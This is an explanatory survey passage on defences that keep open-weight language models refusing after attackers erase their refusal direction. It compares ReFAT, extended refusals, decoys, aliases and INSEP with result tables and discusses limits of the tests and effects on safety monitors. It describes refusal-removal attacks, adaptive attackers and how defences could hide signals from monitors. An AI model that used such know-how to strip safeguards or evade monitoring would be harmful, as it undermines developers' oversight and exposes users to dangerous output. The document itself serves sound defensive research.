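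Refusal training can leave an ability in place for anyone who removes the refusals. Another way to protect a model is to withhold knowledge from it. If a model never learned how to make a particular toxin, it can only guess once its refusals are removed. NPR cites early research in which filtering out material about biological weapons reduced how often models gave potentially harmful information.

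Hacking ability may be especially hard to withhold, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and developers want their models to be good at fixing software. Knowledge about making a biological weapon may be easier to separate from what ordinary users need, although some of it also matters to medicine.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering harmful data out of training could make models "naive" and unable to recognise when someone is using them for malicious purposes. He also doubts that filtering makes a model well behaved. Users can restore some of the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on it or including it in a prompt. But they would first have to find the dangerous material, whereas removing refusals with a refusal direction requires harmful requests but no answers to them.

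## Defences against removal

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data limits what a model can reveal once its refusals are gone. Developers can also make refusals harder to remove by changing the model's parameters before they publish it. Some defences train the model to keep refusing when its main refusal direction is missing. Others mislead anyone who tries to estimate the direction, or make the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests similar along it.

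These defences work only if no undefended copy is public. Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that an attacker with the original parameters can ignore the defended version. Developers can therefore use such methods to protect new models, but not models that people have already downloaded.

### Training refusal to survive erasure

In adversarial training, developers expose a model to attacks so that it learns to withstand them. This is usually slow, because they have to search for an effective attack again and again. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, avoided this search by erasing the refusal direction instead. Their method, ReFAT, erases the direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It recomputes the direction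 every few steps, because training keeps changing the activations. The training data also include harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. After training, the model runs without the erasure.

The researchers chose erasure because jailbreak prompts seemed to have a similar effect. Four kinds of jailbreak moved a model's activations away from refusal along this direction. When the researchers reset the activations' projection onto it to the usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

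The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to harmful requests when the researchers erased the refusal direction. Ordinary refusal training used the same data as ReFAT but did not erase the direction during training.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

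In Llama and Mistral, most of the protection came from training with the direction removed rather than from training on more refusals. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone achieved about two thirds of the improvement, but training with the direction removed still more than halved the remaining attack success rate. ReFAT also helped against jailbreak prompts. It reduced the success rate against Mistral from 69.7% to 21.8% when a second model repeatedly rewrote the requests to get past refusals. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

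Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the refusals in the training data instead. They suspected that refusals are easy to remove because their short, formulaic wording concentrates the signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by the refusal itself and an ethical reason for it. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

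| Model | Ordinary refusals: before and after removal | Extended refusals: before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100%, 20.7% | 100%, 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1%, 15.1% | 100%, 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8%, 13.6% | 100%, 96.7% |

The percentages are refusal rates on 550 harmful questions. The result fits Labunets's finding that the refusal direction comes largely from the first token of each refusal, since an overview of phishing and an overview of burglary open with different words. But the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on the same requests with short refusals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the longer replies. Their judge also sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, so it could count a harmless overview that contained no refusal as a success.

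Removal did more damage to the models with extended refusals. On a knowledge test, the score of the Llama 2 model with extended refusals fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the ordinary model's fell from 47.5% to 46.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. If so, an attacker who removes refusal would also weaken those abilities.

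Defences against one way of removing refusals don't necessarily protect against another. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two safeguards meant to stop people fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. Attacks that needed no fine-tuning, including erasing the refusal direction, raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. The researchers proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which erases the refusal direction during training, much as ReFAT does. Adding ART to the existing safeguards reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%.

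### Decoys and aliases

A difference of means picks up whatever differs most between harmful and harmless requests. Developers can exploit this by adding a large difference that has nothing to do with refusal. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) does this with a few MLP units, chosen because they contribute little to the output. It rewires each unit to read the activation's projection onto the refusal direction and write a decoy signal at right angles to that direction.

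The decoy has to be large for harmful requests and small for harmless ones. With a scaling constant set to 1, the signal's strength is proportional to *a*²σ(*a*), where *a* is the projection and σ is the logistic function. A harmful request with a projection of 6 then produces a signal of about 36, and a harmless one with a projection of 1 produces about 0.7.

Suppose harmful and harmless requests originally differ by 1 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 10 at right angles to it. The difference of means becomes (1, 10), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Erasing this vector's direction mostly erases the decoy.

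Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap between the estimated direction and refusal. For a single direction, the overlap is at most

ρ_R / (*s* − ρ),

where *s* is the size of the decoy difference, ρ is the size of everything else in the difference of means, and ρ_R is the part of that remainder that represents refusal. The formula applies when *s* is larger than ρ. In the example, it gives 1 / (10 − 1) ≈ 0.11, slightly above the true value of 0.10. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse, however, because even a small change to an activation along the refusal direction can affect later layers. Only tests can show whether refusals survive.

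The researchers train only the decoy directions and leave the rest of the model unchanged. During training, they simulate an attack and adjust the decoys so that the attack changes the model's replies as little as possible. Random decoys lowered the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 8B only from 85% to 72%, while trained ones lowered it to 1.8%. One training run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for methods that retrain the model.

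The table compares the decoys with three of those methods on Llama 3 8B. Representation rerouting, or circuit breakers, trains a model so that harmful material diverts its activations from those it would need to write a harmful answer. Representation bending also reshapes activations during training. The second column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack, and the other columns give the attacks' success rates.

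| Defence | Harmless requests answered | Standard attack | Automated search | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported |
| Representation rerouting | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Representation bending | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

The standard attack erases one estimate of the direction. The automated search tries many changes to the parameters and keeps the most successful. The adaptive attacker repeatedly revises the attack in response to the defended model, and the last column gives the highest success rate it reached. All four defences did well in the standard test but badly against the adaptive attacker, so doing well in the standard test is weak evidence that a defence will work once people know about it.

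The adaptive attack also made the models worse at conversation. On a test scored out of 10, the model with decoys ended at 5.82, the one with representation bending at 6.17 and the one with ReFAT at 4.01. Some of the replies that didn't count as successful attacks may therefore have been poor writing rather than refusals.

For the adaptive attack in the last column, Muhamed and colleagues used a different version of the decoys from the one in the other columns. It has eight groups, which protects better against attackers who erase several directions but makes each decoy weaker. If the total strength of the decoys is limited to *B*, spreading it evenly over *k* directions leaves *B*/√*k* for each, so a single decoy of strength 10 becomes four of strength 5. In a separate test, going from one group to four raised the success rate of a one-direction attack from 10% to 27%, but lowered that of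 a 16-direction attack from 5% to 2%. Developers therefore have to guess which kind of attack to expect when they choose the number of groups.

Decoys also worked on other models, keeping the average success rate at or below 8% in all six model families in the standard test. Representation rerouting was much less consistent. It lowered the success rate only from 66.5% to 65.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 90.7% to 77.6% in Qwen3 8B.

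*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a related defence that makes a small addition to one layer and a matching addition to the next. The first disguises the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so anyone who reads the activations there gets a poor estimate of the refusal direction. The second restores the activations to nearly their original values, so the model replies as usual. The researchers trained such pairs across the middle and later layers of four Qwen and Gemma models. They then ran an automated search for changes that would remove refusals without altering ordinary replies much. On average, the lowest refusal rate the search reached was 16.25% for the undefended models and 71.75% for the defended ones.

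Truong's method hides the refusal signal behind aliases, which are small random vectors. It changes the parts of the model that write to the residual stream so that they write an alias instead of the refusal signal, then changes the parts that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. Like the decoys, this requires no further training.

Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when a model has a stronger tendency to refuse. After removal, Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it, compared with 10.0 before any attack. In Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after removal from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the intact model's 7.1. It also lowered Gemma's score on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes this to the larger changes needed in Gemma, which disturb more of the residual stream.

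### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Decoys and aliases leave the original difference between harmful and harmless requests in the model and make it harder to find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train the model to reduce that difference along the refusal direction. The researchers, who work at the bank J.P. Morgan, measure it with a separability ratio:

*d* = (*m*_harmful − *m*_harmless)² / (*V*_harmful + *V*_harmless).

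Here *m* is the average projection of a group of requests onto the difference-of-means direction, and *V* is the variance of those projections. If the averages are 4 apart and each variance is 1, the ratio is 4² / (1 + 1) = 8, and the groups barely overlap. If the gap shrinks to 0.4, the ratio is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08, and a request's projection is almost useless for telling which group it belongs to.

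Dividing by the variances prevents a trivial solution. Halving all the activations would halve the gap, but it would also cut each variance to a quarter, so the ratio would still be 2² / (0.25 + 0.25) = 8. The ratio falls only if the groups overlap more.

Training on this ratio alone could destroy refusal, because a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones has no basis for refusing only the harmful ones. The full loss therefore has four terms:

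loss = λ₁*d*/*d*₀ + λ₂*R* + λ₃*C* + λ₄*P*,

where *d*₀ is the ratio before training and the λs set the weight of each term. *R* rises if the model becomes less likely to give its original refusals to harmful requests, and *C* rises if it becomes less likely to give its original answers to harmless ones. *P* rises if the model fails to refuse after a reply that already begins with agreement. The researchers leave out cases where the original model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one, so that training doesn't reinforce those mistakes.

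At each step, the method draws 128 requests of each kind, selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, and trains on those. It also recomputes the direction, as an attacker would. In Llama 3.2 1B, 150 steps reduced the gap between the averages at one layer from 2.13 to 0.09, while the standard deviation within each group rose from 0.39 to 1.33. The ratio of the squared gap to the sum of the two groups' variances therefore fell from about 15 to almost zero.

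### Comparing seven defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT, ART, aliases, representation rerouting and two general safety methods, latent adversarial training and Booster. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, and Booster aims to protect against harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks they used changed the model's parameters, and the fifth forced the reply to open with agreement.

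They ranked the defences by a composite score, because a low harm score can mean that a model has stopped working. A classifier that looks for harmful content will rate gibberish as safe. The composite multiplies three numbers:

- 1 minus the average harm, as rated by a classifier from 0 to 1
- the lowest of three shares: coherent replies, replies that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse
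- the share of the original model's score on a knowledge test that the defended model keeps, up to a maximum of 1

For INSEP on Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm was 0.0754, the lowest of the three shares was 0.936, and the model kept its full knowledge score. The composite is (1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.865.

The results for aliases on Gemma 2 2B show that a low harm score can be misleading on its own. Average harm was 0.007, far lower than INSEP's 0.060 on the same model. But only 18.6% of the replies were coherent, 17.0% addressed the question, and the model kept 49% of its knowledge score. Its composite is therefore 0.993 × 0.170 × 0.49 = 0.083, compared with 0.660 for the undefended model. When another model with the same defence was asked about a prank, its reply consisted of document headings and numbers.

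The table gives averages over the eight models, except that aliases are averaged over seven because the researchers could not apply them to Phi-4. The last column gives the harm from the most effective attack on each model instead of the average harm.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
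| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Aliases had the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite score. INSEP had the lowest harm and the highest composite score, and it remained nearly as effective when the attacker could choose the best attack. Its advantage was smallest on Mistral 7B, where it scored 0.629 and ART scored 0.614. It also raised the share of harmless requests that Phi-4 refused from 10.3% to 21.7%.

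The researchers also retrained INSEP with parts of the loss removed. On Qwen2.5 7B, the composite was 0.878 with the full loss and 0.705 without the separability term. Judged by average harm alone, the version trained without the term that preserves ordinary answers would look better than the full one (0.031 against 0.056), but its share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 59% and its composite dropped to 0.486.

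### Limits of the tests

In most of these studies, the researchers who invented a defence also chose the tests and settings for its competitors. The results for ReFAT show how much this can matter. Yu and colleagues found that it greatly reduced harmful answers, but in Brugere and colleagues' INSEP comparison it did worse than no defence. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its description, and they trained it on different data and tested it on different models. Muhamed and colleagues tested a published ReFAT version of Llama 3 and found strong protection in the standard test. However, that model answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with the 97.6% that Yu and colleagues reported for theirs.

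Better settings can also change the results considerably. Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 configurations each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The best composite score for representation rerouting rose from 0.459 to 0.763, and the best for aliases rose from 0.416 to 0.743. Neither reached the 0.864 that INSEP scored with its default settings, but the averages in the table probably understate what the other methods can do. The comparison also leaves out extended refusals, decoys and *Bait-and-Recover*. The last two appeared after the researchers ran their tests.

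INSEP has not been tested against an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction on the defended model. This omission is important because the decoys and their competitors did badly against an adaptive attacker. A less demanding test on Llama 3.2 1B provides some evidence. In that test, the attacker looked for a usable direction in more places than INSEP had defended, and the worst-case harm was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Extending INSEP to the additional places reduced the worst-case harm to 0.133 but made training longer.

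The attackers in the main comparison also estimated the direction from many of the same requests that INSEP had used in training, which could have made the defence look stronger than it is. But when the researchers used unrelated requests on Llama 3.2 1B, the average harm was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 without the defence. They also acknowledge that if refusal has several directions, as the work on refusal cones suggests, a defence may have to reduce the separation along all of them together, which they haven't tried.

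These defences don't protect against harmful fine-tuning, which the main comparison excludes. In a small check on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of fine-tuning produced an average harm of 0.727 in the undefended model and 0.717 in the model with INSEP. No defence differed from the undefended model by more than 0.07. At best, these methods force an attacker to use fine-tuning, which takes more work and requires examples of harmful answers.

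### Effects on monitors

Developers can also use a refusal or harm signal to monitor a model, so a defence that hides the signal from attackers could hide it from developers too. None of these studies tested a working monitor on a defended model. Brugere and colleagues came closest by measuring how well different readings of the activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

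In the undefended Llama 3.2 1B, the projection onto the difference of means ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP training, it did so 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. A monitor that relied on this projection would stop working. But a linear classifier that also accounted for how the activations vary within each group still ranked 99.9% of the pairs correctly. Developers could probably restore a monitor by training a new classifier on the defended model.

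Such a classifier may not measure the same thing, though. The direction it used already separated the two groups in the first layer of the undefended model, before the model could have done much to decide whether to refuse. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the content of the request. The classifier might detect openly harmful requests but miss disguised ones, and it might not predict whether the model will refuse. The test requests came from the same collections as the training requests, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle jailbreaks.

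Decoys would probably affect monitors differently. They leave the original refusal signal in place, so a monitor built before the defence could still work. A monitor built afterwards from a difference of means would mostly measure the decoy. Since the decoy responds strongly to harmful requests, that monitor might still detect many of them, but nobody has reported testing this.

Publishing a monitor along with a defended model could also be risky if attackers could use the monitor's direction to remove refusals. This did not happen in Llama 3.2 1B with INSEP, where erasing the linear classifier's direction produced an average harm of 0.036, about the same as the 0.032 from erasing the difference of means.
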